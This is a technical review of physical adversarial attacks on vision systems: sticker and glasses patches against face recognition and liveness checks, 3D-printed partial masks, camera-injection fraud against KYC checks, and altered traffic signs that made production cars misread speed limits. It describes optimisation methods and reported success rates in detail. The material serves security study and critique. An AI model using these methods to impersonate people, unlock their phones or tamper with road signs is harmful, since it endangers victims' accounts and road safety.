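An attacker who can only read a model's scores has to search by trial and error, but can use fewer queries by describing the patch with few numbers. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) vary only the position and rotation of an ordinary decorative sticker. They leave its pattern unchanged, which avoids printing error, and keep it off the eyes and mouth so that it does not interfere with liveness checks.

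The search starts with 120 random placements and creates new ones by combining them:

new = best + 0.5 · (A − B)

where A and B are two placements chosen at random. If the best placement has an angle of 30 degrees and the other two have angles of 50 and 10, the new angle is 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 degrees. A new placement replaces an old one only if it works better. Wei and colleagues had found that harmful positions cluster together on the face, so the search also tries the neighbours of good placements in eight directions. Once the model's top two names have similar scores, the search begins to raise the score of the second.

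In one digital test, this method made a FaceNet classifier misidentify 76.3% of photos after an average of 478 queries. Trying every position at 30 angles succeeded on 79.5% of photos but took 11,640 queries. Across three stickers, three classifiers and two photo collections, dodging succeeded on 43% to 82% of photos and took 442 to 691 queries on average. These averages include only successful attacks, so an attacker should expect to need more queries. Against a commercial identification service, dodging succeeded on 39% to 46% of photos after 467 to 524 queries.

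The attack also worked on real faces. Nine people wore stickers at the computed positions and turned their heads in front of a camera. Depending on the person and the model, the attack succeeded in 82% to 98% of video frames. When the search ignored the curve of the face, the rate was 33% to 60%. These nine were only some of the people tested, so their results may be better than average.

Kaznacheev and colleagues search for the pattern itself in GaP (2025), the forehead patch introduced earlier. The search starts with a blank patch. Each round generates several random blurred grey ellipses, adds each one separately to the current patch, and uses the model to measure the similarity between patched and clean photos of the same person. If three ellipses give similarities of 0.58, 0.61 and 0.55, the search keeps the third, which gives the lowest similarity, and builds on it in the next round.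 The search is greedy because it takes the best option in each round without looking ahead. To escape dead ends, it periodically restarts from a blank patch and saves the best patch found so far.

Each round uses 32 queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues give the total as about 10,000 in their abstract but roughly 20,000 in their description of the search. Much of the improvement comes in the first few thousand queries.

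The search works best when tightly restricted. A symmetrical grey patch made ArcFace fail to match 80.7% of photo pairs. Allowing colour lowered this to 70.1%, and allowing an asymmetrical pattern lowered it to 65.4%. The less restricted searches could in principle have found the same symmetrical grey patch, so the drop means those searches were less efficient, not that colourful or asymmetrical patches are weaker.

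Much of GaP's apparent transfer to FaceNet may come from that model's sensitivity to any unfamiliar forehead. GaP succeeded on 86.4% of pairs with FaceNet, which played no part in the search, but pasting a piece of another person's forehead in the same place succeeded on 68.2%. With ArcFace, the pasted forehead succeeded on only 5.7%. The same doubt applies to the videos of ten volunteers walking towards a camera, for which Kaznacheev and colleagues report no control patch. In these videos, FaceNet misidentified the wearer in 92% to 99% of frames and ArcFace in 63% to 72%.

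Trimming GaP's lower edge, near the eyebrows, almost removed its effect, while trimming the top changed little. This is consistent with the AdvHat sticker's drift towards the eyes and with *On adversarial patches*, which found that forehead patches worked better close to the eyebrows.

### A patch on a phone screen

DiPA (Leonenkova et al., 2026) displays the patch on a phone held near the mouth instead of printing it. The user uploads a portrait and receives personalised patches within ten minutes to an hour. The algorithm lowers the similarity scores from three surrogate models, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace. Because these models accept only small images, it optimises a higher-resolution patch and shrinks it by median pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its median value.

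Five volunteers tried the patches on a commercial face recognition camera whose model the researchers did not know. A trial was a success if the camera reported an identity other than the user's. The researchers also used two other systems to measure the similarity between patched and clean photos. A lower similarity score is better for the attacker.

| Patch on the phone | Successful camera trials | Similarity, Face++ | Similarity, MobileFaceNet |
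|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier patches | 24% to 28% | 0.784 to 0.804 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| DiPA without the smoothness term | 48% | 0.777 | 0.17 |
| DiPA with the smoothness term | 56% | 0.755 | 0.15 |

Leonenkova and colleagues argue that a patch shown on a screen does not need the smoothness term and transfers better without it. Their results do not support this, since the version with the term did better on all three systems. The difference on the camera is small, though. Five people with five patches each and five trials per patch make 125 trials, so the version with the term would have succeeded 70 times and the version without it 60 times. But every success rate in the comparison is a multiple of 4%, as it would be with only 25 outcomes. In that case the counts would be 14 and 12.

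The pattern from *Adversarial Mask*, one of the earlier patches, succeeded in 28% of trials. That is far below its result in the corridor, but here it was shown on a flat phone screen, which is a poor substitute for a mask that wraps around the face, and the camera's model was unknown. The result does not show how well the mask itself would work against this camera.

Leonenkova and colleagues report that the person is still detected correctly when the screen is black, white or random, but they give no rates for these controls. They also did not test the attack against proprietary defences.

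### Hiding the face from the detector

DiPA lets the camera's detector find the face and interferes only with identification. Other patches stop the detector from finding a face at all. The system then has nothing to align or compare, so its match threshold and gallery have no effect.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, designed cheek patches that prevent face detection without knowledge of the target detector. They computed a heat map for each of several public face detectors, showing which parts of the image it relies on. They then merged these maps and optimised a patch to make the detectors rely on areas away from the face. They report that, in tests with 17 people, the patches disabled face detection on four smartphones, a laptop and a surveillance camera, including in closed apps such as the payment service Alipay. The patches still worked when people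 wore hats or glasses.

Evading recognition and evading detection leave different traces. If a surveillance system detects a face but cannot identify it, an operator may still have a clear picture to examine. If it detects no face, it may store no face image, although the person is still visible in the video. Success at one is also weak evidence of success at the other. For example, the recognition rates for the adversarial mask exclude every frame in which the system found no face.

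### Dodging as privacy protection

The same patch can help a wanted person get past a surveillance camera or protect someone who never agreed to face recognition, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second use. People in public places usually cannot prevent a camera from recording them and may not know that it is running face recognition. Police have also wrongly accused people after false matches.

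*Adversarial Camouflage* describes a way to avoid face recognition at protests and parades using only face paint. Its algorithm adjusts the width, angle and colours of simple stripes or chevrons to find one pattern that works on many faces. The Luxembourg Army funded the research, and the paper also mentions military uses. It addresses the risk of misuse by arguing that a criminal would do better to cover his face, and that the paint is meant to make mass surveillance more expensive, not to provide complete anonymity. But a protester could cover his face too, so the paint is mainly useful where face coverings are illegal or too conspicuous.

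Face paint was much less effective on real faces than in simulation. When an image generator added the patterns to photos, the strongest one lowered the average accuracy of ten recognition models to 26%. The researchers then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photos in good light, from five angles and two distances. Average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the strongest one. Accuracy fell to 49% for one version of FaceNet but stayed above 90% for all three transformer models. The paint usually lowered the similarity score, but often not below the threshold for a match. Several volunteers said that Face ID no longer unlocked their phones, which may be because phones use stricter thresholds. A surveillance operator who wants to miss fewer people can choose a lower threshold.

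Petrelli and colleagues started with 120 disguise ideas from six product designers instead of with an algorithm. They tested 50 of the ideas in the lab and developed seven for trials with volunteers. Masks that covered only the nose and mouth failed in the lab. The researchers say this contradicts the *Adversarial Mask* result, but the two findings are compatible because the designers' masks had no computed pattern, and ordinary masks also failed to hide most people in Zolfi's corridor.

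In the main trial, 39 people walked towards a camera in each disguise. The researchers ran the videos through 54 combinations of open-source software, and reran them through newer models in 2024. The table gives the best accuracy any combination achieved for the 22 white participants.

| Disguise | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 68% |
| Fabric tube over the face, printed with lines | 18% | 76% |
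| Fabric tube over the face, printed with blobs | 33% | 90% |
| Hat that shines white light on the face | 55% | 45% |

A real system would use one combination for every disguise, so its accuracy would probably be lower. The 33% figure also can't be a share of all 22 people, because that combination detected only six faces in their videos. The figure seems to leave out people whose faces the software never detected, which makes the older system look better than it was.

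The newer models recognised most of the people in the fabric tubes from the existing recordings. A disguise that defeats today's software may therefore fail later if the operator keeps the video, and the wearer cannot improve the disguise after being filmed. This matters more to a protester who fears being identified months later than to someone who only needs to get past a camera once.

Dodging can also harm other people, because a system that fails to recognise the wearer may name someone else. In the older tests, the software mistook white participants for one particular man 55 times when they were undisguised and about 950 times when they were disguised. There were ten disguise conditions for every undisguised one, so the disguises raised the rate of these errors by about 70%. If that man were on a police watchlist, people disguising themselves to protect their privacy could cause more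 false reports about him.

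## Impersonation against phones and access-control systems on the market

To unlock another person's phone, an attacker must match that person's record and pass presentation attack detection. In January 2021 the Chinese company RealAI reported that glasses with a printed pattern had unlocked 19 of 20 phones.

### Glasses that unlocked 19 phones

*Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reports that RealAI, which grew out of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tested an attack on 20 phones. An algorithm used a photo of the phone's owner to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes, and a tester wore the printed pattern on a glasses frame. All 19 Android phones unlocked within 15 minutes. They came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. The twentieth phone,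 an iPhone 11, stayed locked. The team also passed the face checks of some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

RealAI warned that the attack would become much easier if someone released the algorithm. Kang does not name the phones, or say how many people wore the glasses or how many attempts each phone took. According to BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a summary of a Chinese post, every phone held the same enrolled face, so the 19 successes involve one victim and possibly one wearer. This is a weakness because the success of eyeglass attacks can vary widely between pairs of people, as it did in the first eyeglass study.

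Neither account mentions a control, such as glasses with an ordinary printout of the owner's eyes. Some phones of that period were easy to fool without any optimised pattern. Gonzalez and Moles (2022), in *Facial Recognition Research*, tested five Android phones that used only the ordinary front camera for face unlock. They unlocked every phone with photos and masks for at least one of five enrolled people. If RealAI's phones were similar, a simple photo might have unlocked some too.

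The iPhone probably resisted because Apple's Face ID measures the shape of the face, using projected infrared dots, instead of relying on a colour image. A pattern computed to change the colours in a photo would produce the right shape only by chance. But the test included only one iPhone, which also differs from the other phones in its recognition model, match threshold and other checks, so the result can't show that depth sensing made the difference.

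Another demonstration with glasses did unlock an iPhone, but without impersonating anyone. MacRumors' *Researchers Demonstrated Method for Bypassing Face ID on an 'Unconscious' Victim's iPhone* (2019) describes how researchers from Tencent used glasses and tape to get past the liveness check. They put the glasses on the phone's owner, whose face was already enrolled.

### Searching inside a face generator

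A locked phone gives an attacker almost no feedback, so the patch has to transfer from a surrogate model. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) examined why impersonation patches so often fail to transfer. Several of the researchers worked at RealAI. The glasses in the paper may resemble those in the demonstration, though Kang does not say which method RealAI used.

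They found two signs that the usual pixel-by-pixel optimisation overfits, meaning that it exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. First, patches that started from the victim's face transferred better than those that started from the attacker's, even though both searches succeeded on the surrogate. Second, as the researchers raised the limit on how far each pixel could change, success on other models rose until the limit reached about 40 brightness levels and then fell.

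Their method, GenAP, restricts the search to patterns that look like parts of a face. It uses a generator, a neural network trained to turn a list of numbers s into a realistic picture of a face, h(s). The patched image is

x' = (1 − M) · x + M · h(s)

This is the mask formula from the first section, with the generated face in place of the free pattern p. The attacker adjusts s instead of the pixels, using the gradient backpropagated through the face model and the generator. This lets the patch change features such as the shape of an eyebrow or the colour of an eye, but makes it hard for the patch to become noise that affects only the surrogate.

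Xiao and colleagues tested impersonation on 400 digital image pairs per dataset, with the patch confined to the shape of an eyeglass frame. For one of the datasets, the table gives the share of pairs on which impersonation succeeded. ArcFace was the surrogate model, and Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services.

| Patch | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own features, pasted on | 37.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 9.0% |
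| Pixels optimised, starting from the attacker's face | 36.8% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Pixels optimised, starting from the victim's face | 49.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 7.5% |
| GenAP | 58.3% | 46.3% | 34.3% | 17.0% |

The accounts of the RealAI demonstration lack the control in the first row, which is pasting on a piece of the victim's photo with no optimisation. This fooled Face++ in almost a quarter of pairs, and it did slightly better on all four systems than ordinary optimisation starting from the attacker's face. GenAP added 10 percentage points on Face++ and 8 on Aliyun, but most attempts on both services still failed.

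The choice of surrogate also matters. With FaceNet as the surrogate, GenAP succeeded on Face++ in 12.5% of pairs and on Aliyun in 6%, so pasting would have worked better. Dodging was far easier, and GenAP patches made with ArcFace as the surrogate stopped Aliyun from recognising the wearer in 99% of pairs.

To test whether the patches transfer because they resemble faces, the researchers then replaced the face generator with one of the same design trained on pictures of cars. The resulting patches still fooled ArcFace, the surrogate, in 98.5% of pairs, but they fooled CosFace in only 9.5% and FaceNet in 10.8%. This is good evidence for their explanation, because both generators could produce patches that fooled the surrogate, but only the face generator produced patches that transferred well.

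The physical test was much smaller. One volunteer wore printed glasses for each of three victims, and the researchers compared 100 frontal video frames with the victims' photos. The average cosine similarity was between 0.12 and 0.27 on CosFace and between 0.23 and 0.33 on FaceNet. FaceNet's best threshold is about 0.42 in *RobFR*, the benchmark described in the first section. At that threshold, an average frame would not have matched any of the three victims.

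### Adding pose and light

GenAP optimises the patch on a flat photo. When the wearer looks down, or a lamp lights one side of his face, the camera sees a different pattern. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, simulate these changes with a three-dimensional model of the attacker's head, built from a single photo. Their method, Face3DAdv, looks for the colours t that solve

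t̂ = arg min over t of E[ D(R(t, V, L), victim) ]

R(t, V, L) is an image of the head with the patch on it, seen from viewpoint V in light L. D is the squared distance between that image's embedding and the victim's. E averages over many viewpoints and lights, which extends expectation over transformation to a three-dimensional head whose shape stays fixed.

The algorithm draws a condition more often if the patch still performs badly in it. The chance of drawing a condition is proportional to e^D, where D is its current distance. If D is 0.7 from the front, 1.0 from the side and 1.6 from below, the algorithm draws these views 21%, 28% and 51% of the time. In the published comparison, this weighting raised success rates by at most 2.3 percentage points and slightly lowered two of the nine, so the range of poses and lighting probably accounts for most of the method's advantage.

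The simulator produced 37,600 test images of 200 people, with heads turned or tilted by up to 15 degrees. In the hardest test on one dataset, which combined turns, tilts and changes of light, glasses computed on CosFace fooled CosFace in 48% of images when made with GenAP and in 72% when made with Face3DAdv. Success on ArcFace, which was not used to make the glasses, rose from 21% with GenAP to 31% with Face3DAdv.

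Five volunteers then wore printed glasses, each trying to impersonate an assigned person. The success rates below are for the CosFace model. The last column shows how often the wearers passed a commercial liveness service.

| Method | Head tilted up or down | Head turned sideways | Changing light | Passed as live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAP | 42% | 54% | 58% | 5% |
| Face3DAdv | 65% | 69% | 72% | 86% |

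The difference in the last column matters most for real products. Half of the GenAP results might look good enough to an attacker, but the liveness service rejects 95% of them. Yang and colleagues 3D-printed the Face3DAdv glasses and attribute their success to leaving the depth of the face almost unchanged. The methods differed in both pattern and object, so the test does not isolate the effect of shape.

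RealAI's testers reportedly used printed glasses to pass the checks of banking and government apps, which seems to conflict with this result. The apps may have used weaker checks than this service did, or none, but Kang's report does not show whether that was the case.

### Why flat patches show up, and what AT3D changes

A depth camera measures the distance to each point on the face. The bridge of the nose might be 2 cm closer to the camera than the outer corners of the eyes, but a flat strip of paper covering both will appear at nearly the same distance everywhere, whatever colours are printed on it. The strip's edge may also stand out from the cheek.

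An infrared camera can also help the system detect the patch. Ink that matches skin in a colour image may reflect infrared light quite differently, so the patch can appear unusually bright or dark. An attacker can design for infrared alone, as Cohen and Sharif did with their frames for near-infrared recognition, but it is harder to make one object look right in colour, depth and infrared images at once.

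*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) tries to do this with a method called AT3D. Yang and colleagues, again including researchers at RealAI, print a thin piece of artificial face that follows the contours of the real one. The attacker wears it over the eyes and nose. In the paper's samples, the print looks much like a real face in all three kinds of image.

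The usual way to optimise such an object is to adjust a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The mesh for the eyes and nose has 35,709 corner points, each with three coordinates and three colour values, which makes 214,254 numbers in all. A search with that much freedom tends to overfit the surrogate, and it can also leave spikes or make the surface pass through itself. AT3D instead adjusts the coefficients of a statistical face model:

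shape = average shape + B₁α + B₂β

colour = average colour + B₃τ

Each B holds a set of standard variations that the model learned from real faces. The 80 numbers in α control identity, the 64 in β control expression and the 80 in τ control colour, 224 in total. If one variation moves the tip of the nose forward by 3 mm and the bridge by 1 mm, doubling its coefficient moves them by 6 mm and 2 mm. Neighbouring points move together, so the result still looks like a face and a printer can produce it. This is the same reasoning as in GenAP, applied to solid shapes instead of pictures.

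AT3D fooled one commercial recognition service in 87% of 400 pairs in digital tests, with ArcFace as the surrogate and the patch over the eyes and nose. Directly adjusting the mesh points succeeded in 75% of pairs, and a flat patch in 36%. The flat patch was at some disadvantage because its pixels could change by only 40 levels.

The starting point again made a large difference. In another digital test with a different surrogate, the success rate on the same service rose from 42% when starting from the attacker's own face to 85% when starting from the victim's features in the attacker's pose.

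### AT3D on services, phones and access control

For the physical tests, Yang and colleagues printed a patch for each of 50 attacker-victim pairs. They tested recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, and anti-spoofing services from Tencent, Aliyun, SenseID and FaceID (a Face++ product, not Apple's Face ID). They also tested two phones with colour and depth cameras, and two access-control systems with colour, depth and infrared cameras. They identify the systems only by number, to avoid exposing a particular product.

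| System | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition service 1 | 50 | Average similarity rose from 22 to 82 |
| Recognition service 2 | 50 | Average similarity rose from 9 to 84 |
| Recognition service 3 | 50 | Average similarity rose from 24 to 75 |
| Anti-spoofing services 1 to 4 | 50 each | 46, 48, 41 and 48 passed as live |
| Device 1 | 50 | 23 accepted |
| Device 2 | 10 | 6 accepted |
| Device 3 | 10 | 7 accepted |
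| Device 4 | 10 | 3 accepted |

The similarity scores run up to 100. Their average does not show how many pairs would have matched, because that depends on the threshold and on how widely the scores varied. The device results are easier to interpret, because an attack succeeded only if the device recognised the attacker as the victim and accepted the face as real.

On Device 1, 33 of the 50 pairs scored above the threshold of 70, but 10 of those failed the second requirement, the anti-spoofing check. The attack therefore succeeded for 46% of pairs on the complete device, whereas an evaluation of the recognition model alone would have given 66%. The check stopped about 30% of the attackers who had matched, compared with 4% to 18% on the four online services. The device's extra sensors may explain the difference.

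The other devices were each tested on ten pairs, which is too few to compare them. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with about 7% to 65%. Device 1 accepted enrolments in batches and returned similarity scores, which suggests it was an access-control terminal and not a phone. If so, the evidence on phones comes from only 20 attempts, counting one per pair. Every device, including both phones with their depth cameras, accepted at least three impersonators. Depth sensing therefore does not stop every object with a plausible shape, though it may have stopped RealAI's flat glasses.

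The tests also lack an important control, a three-dimensional print of the victim's real eyes and nose without any optimisation. AT3D starts from those features, and GenAP's results show that pasting on even a flat copy of them can fool a service. The physical tests are therefore good evidence that a partial printed mask can defeat some commercial systems, but weaker evidence of how much the adversarial optimisation contributed.

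### How laboratories test the liveness check

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, measures how often the check accepts an attack:

APCER = N(attacks accepted as genuine) / N(attacks presented)

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate. Testers calculate it separately for each type of attack object, so that good results with paper photos don't hide bad ones with silicone masks. They also report how often the check rejects genuine users, because a system that rejected everyone would have a perfect APCER. For a complete system, another rate measures the share of attacks that both pass the check and match the victim.

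If AT3D's prints are treated as one type of attack object, the four online services had an APCER of 82% to 96%. The corresponding rate for the complete system was 46% on device 1.

Android uses a measure of the complete system called the spoof acceptance rate. Gonzalez and Moles calculate it as

SAR = N(unlocks) / (U · E) × 100%

where E is the number of enrolled faces and U is the number of attempts on each, normally 20 in their tests. Android's strongest class of biometric unlock allows a rate of at most 7% and the middle class at most 20%. A phone in the weakest class can use face unlock for the screen, but other apps cannot rely on it to authorise a payment, for example. With one face and 20 attempts, each unlock adds 5 percentage points, so one success would meet the limit for the strongest class and two would not. A reliable result needs many more attempts.

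Another problem with a single rate is that a low average could hide one user whose phone unlocks for almost any good photo. In their tests on the five phones, Gonzalez and Moles sorted the flat-image results by whether the phone unlocked reliably, occasionally or never, and found differences between the five enrolled people. They note that five people are too few to establish a link with ethnicity.

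Neither measure requires an optimised patch. The ISO standard sets out how to count and report attacks but leaves the choice of attack objects to the tester. Gonzalez and Moles used photos on a screen, printed cut-outs and three-dimensional masks, none of them optimised against a face model. A phone can therefore get a good result without being tested against an adversarial patch.

Adding patches to these tests would be complicated. A laboratory can use the same type of silicone mask on every phone, but a patch's strength depends on the surrogate model and on how well the patch's maker optimised it. A phone might pass because the laboratory chose the wrong surrogate. Tests with patches would be most informative if the manufacturer gave the laboratory its model for a white-box attack.

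A person wearing a patch can also pass some liveness checks, because he is alive and can move normally. *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* describes checks for blinking and lip movement, which work against paper photos but not against replayed video, and checks for open eyes directed at the phone. To stop someone wearing a patch, a check has to detect the object on his face. The AT3D tests covered only checks that require no action from the user, not those that require him to turn his head or open his mouth.

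### Cheaper ways to pass as someone else

Some face recognition products can still be fooled with a photo, so an attacker has no reason to compute a patch for them. OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026) reports that consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei tested 30 models of smart lock, and that three with face recognition opened easily to photos. The share among locks with face recognition is higher than one in ten if some of the 30 models lacked it.

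Public terminals have had the same weakness. Fortune (2019) reported that the AI company Kneron used high-quality masks to make purchases through Alipay and WeChat in shops in Asia. At Schiphol airport in the Netherlands, a photo on a phone screen fooled a self-boarding terminal. Such a mask takes more work than a photo, but its maker only has to copy the victim's appearance and does not need a surrogate model.

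Attackers can also combine a printed photo with coloured light. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that this method had a success rate of 88% against a complete recognition pipeline. Respondents to their industry survey considered simple, accessible attacks a greater threat than more sophisticated ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who propose glasses with infrared lasers instead of patches, write that attacks with visible patterns often look suspicious, are disrupted by environmental noise or have limited success in practice.

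In remote identity checks, an attacker can bypass the camera with an injection attack, in which software on his phone replaces the live feed with a prepared video. He doesn't have to worry about printing errors, lighting or paper edges. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* distinguishes this from a presentation attack, in which the attacker shows something to a working camera. KYC stands for "know your customer", banks' identity check on new clients.

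SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that iProov's team passed such a check in a test environment with widely available face-swap and virtual camera software. iProov sells identity verification, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025) describes a different kind of test for this threat, the European standard CEN 18099, which covers injection attacks. A system that does well at presentation attack detection may still be vulnerable to injection attacks.

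At the RSA security conference in March 2026, researcher Jake Moore described opening a real bank account with AI-generated images of a face, according to ID Tech Wire's *RSAC Talk Demonstrated Working Exploits Against Live Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). RealAI reported a similar result in 2021 using printed glasses, which Moore did not use. DiPA, a 2026 patch displayed on a phone screen, was tested against a commercial camera, but its users were trying to avoid recognition, not to impersonate a chosen person.

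Injection is much less useful against a stranger's locked phone or an office door, because the attacker does not control the software behind the camera. He has to show the camera something, and a patch is worthwhile mainly if the system rejects photos and a full mask would attract attention. Glasses are less conspicuous than a mask, but AT3D's more effective version loses some of that advantage because it covers the nose as well as the eyes.

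### The MITRE exercise and the criminal record

*Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a record on the website PromptRiskDB, describes an attack on a commercial face identification service by MITRE's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and PromptRiskDB republishes records from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems. According to the record, the team had a valid account with access to the service's programming interface. It used expectation over transformation to optimise a physical patch on a surrogate model, and the patch caused the targeted misclassifications.

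The exercise shows that people outside the research groups behind these methods could make a patch work against a commercial service. They needed more than a patch, since the attack took ten recorded steps and included ordinary intrusion techniques such as using a valid account. The record does not name the service or give a success rate, so it does not show how reliable the patch was.

ATLAS classifies such patches as physical countermeasures. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* defines these to include adversarial patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises and decoys. PromptRiskDB rates the technique as "demonstrated" and lists only one case in this category, the red team's exercise, with no criminal use of an adversarial patch.

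A fraud case in the same collection did not involve a patch, although MITRE (2023) calls it an "adversarial attack" on a foreign tax authority's face recognition and puts the losses at more than $77 million. PromptRiskDB reports that two people in China gained access to a local government's tax system by feeding generated video to the face check through a virtual camera app, set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients, beginning in 2018.

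The lack of recorded crimes is only weak evidence that none have happened. A successful impersonation may look like an ordinary login, and a victim who later finds money missing has little reason to suspect patterned glasses. Companies may also prefer not to publish such cases. But the tax fraud was discovered, and it used video, which needs no printing and works from anywhere. Criminals have good reason to prefer that method to a patch made for one wearer and one victim.

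## Altered signs tested on production cars

In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign had made older Teslas read the limit as 85 mph. When the driver switched on cruise control, the car began to speed up. Most earlier experiments had tested only the output of a classifier or detector, whereas this one also showed the effect on the car's speed. Later tests used computed patterns on newer cars, most of which still recognised the signs.

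### How stickers became a strip of tape

Researchers at McAfee began by trying to reproduce the RP2 stickers. They trained a classifier on the LISA signs, connected it to a webcam, and computed stickers that made it classify a stop sign as an "Added Lane" sign. Cars of the time did not brake for stop signs automatically, but some used speed limits, so the team switched to speed limit signs. New stickers on a 35 mph sign made the webcam classifier classify it as 45 mph and also fooled three standard networks.

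The team then tested a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both of which used Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. Four stickers made the Model X read 35 as 85. The researchers reduced the number of stickers to find out when the misreading would stop, but it still occurred with only a piece of electrical tape, about 2 inches (5 cm) long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

The tape was not designed by an algorithm, so it is not strictly an adversarial patch. Its success also casts doubt on how much the computed pattern contributed to the result with four stickers. The webcam classifier could still read signs with stickers in random places, but McAfee does not report the same control for the Tesla's camera, which may have just been poor at telling a 3 from an 8.

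The test is better evidence of what happens after a misreading. A Tesla feature called Speed Assist could pass the detected limit to the cruise control. Whenever the camera misread the sign, the car accelerated towards 85 mph, though apparently only if the driver engaged cruise control by double-tapping its lever. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) states that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee itself says the driver braked well before the car reached 85.

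McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in autumn 2019, and neither announced a fix for the existing cars. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera handled such signs, and in a brief test by McAfee, the signs did not fool a 2020 car with the latest version. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, and its newest cars did not appear to read traffic signs when McAfee published its report.

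Mobileye also argued that the taped sign could fool a person. McAfee found that many viewers did not notice the tape, but neither company reports testing the sign on drivers passing it at speed. When a drone projected a false sign, Mobileye objected that an input counts as spoofing only if a person would not be expected to recognise it as an attack, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* later described the projection method as fooling the Mobileye 630 PRO. Under Mobileye's two objections, a sign would count as an attack only if people read it correctly and noticed nothing odd about it.

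Researchers at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, had already tried computed signs on a production car. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) made signs to fool one classifier, used them against others, and reported success in drive-by tests of the car's sign reader.

### A 40 km/h sign that one car did not display

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, made whole replacement signs to the material and size specifications of real ones. Later papers call their method FTE, after the title. The researchers computed the patterns using YOLO v5, trained on a Chinese dataset of traffic signs, and mainly attacked a 40 km/h speed limit sign. They added blur and loss of resolution to the usual random transformations because a car's camera shakes and captures little detail in distant signs.

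YOLO v5 predicts 25,200 boxes for an image of 640 by 640 pixels, and most of them have nothing to do with the sign. For the hiding attack, the algorithm keeps the boxes that overlap the sign well and selects the ten with the highest probability of containing it. For one image, it then minimises

L = (c/10) · Σⱼ 1/(1 − Pⱼ) + ‖x − x'‖²

where Pⱼ is the probability in box j, x is the original sign and x' is the altered one. The second term keeps the altered sign similar to the original, and a larger c allows a stronger pattern. A box with a probability of 0.9 contributes 10 to the sum, one with 0.5 contributes 2, and one with 0.1 contributes about 1.1. The optimisation therefore concentrates on the boxes where the detector is most confident. The 2018 version of RP2 had lowered only the single highest probability at each step.

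Jia and colleagues filmed the signs from a car driving at 20 to 30 km/h within 30 metres of them, then ran the videos through YOLO v5. The attack that hid signs from the detector succeeded in 96% of 824 frames. A pattern designed to make the detector read 40 as 60 succeeded in 93% of 645 frames, and one designed to cause any wrong reading succeeded in 90% of 525 frames. An appearing attack, designed to make the detector read a meaningless pattern as a 5 km/h sign, succeeded in 60% of 630 frames.

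The hiding attack also transferred well to four other detectors, succeeding in 71% to 98% of frames. But the researchers had trained all four on the same photos as YOLO v5, and an attacker could not expect a car's detector to have been trained on those photos. The appearing attack succeeded in only 12% to 55% of frames on the four detectors.

The team then drove an unnamed new 2021 car past its signs. The car recognised only speed limits and displayed each one after passing the sign. It displayed 40 after an ordinary sign, but not after the sign designed to go undetected or the one designed to be misread in any way. The paper does not report that the car displayed a different limit, so both signs may have had the same effect. The paper also does not give the number of trials, but Wang and colleagues, who tested FTE on other cars, confirmed with the team that it had tried each attack only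 once.

### Three attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose three hiding attacks that had already fooled a model other than the surrogate in physical tests: the 2018 version of RP2, FTE, and the attack by Zhao and colleagues, which they call SIB after the paper's title, *Seeing isn't Believing*.

None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. Using the original surrogate models and distances, they measured success rates of 60.5% for RP2 (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% for SIB (60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (98.8%). Poor reproduction therefore probably does not explain failures on the cars, though this check did not cover the new versions of the attacks that the team computed for the car tests.

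For those tests, the team computed each of the three attacks on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, once for a stop sign and once for a 25 mph sign. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and Car 2 both. With five recognition functions to attack, there were 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate.

The researchers tested on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They started about 50 metres from the sign, drove at the site's limit of 5 mph (8 km/h), and made three runs for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the speed limit on passing a speed limit sign, or did not display a stop sign before passing it. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

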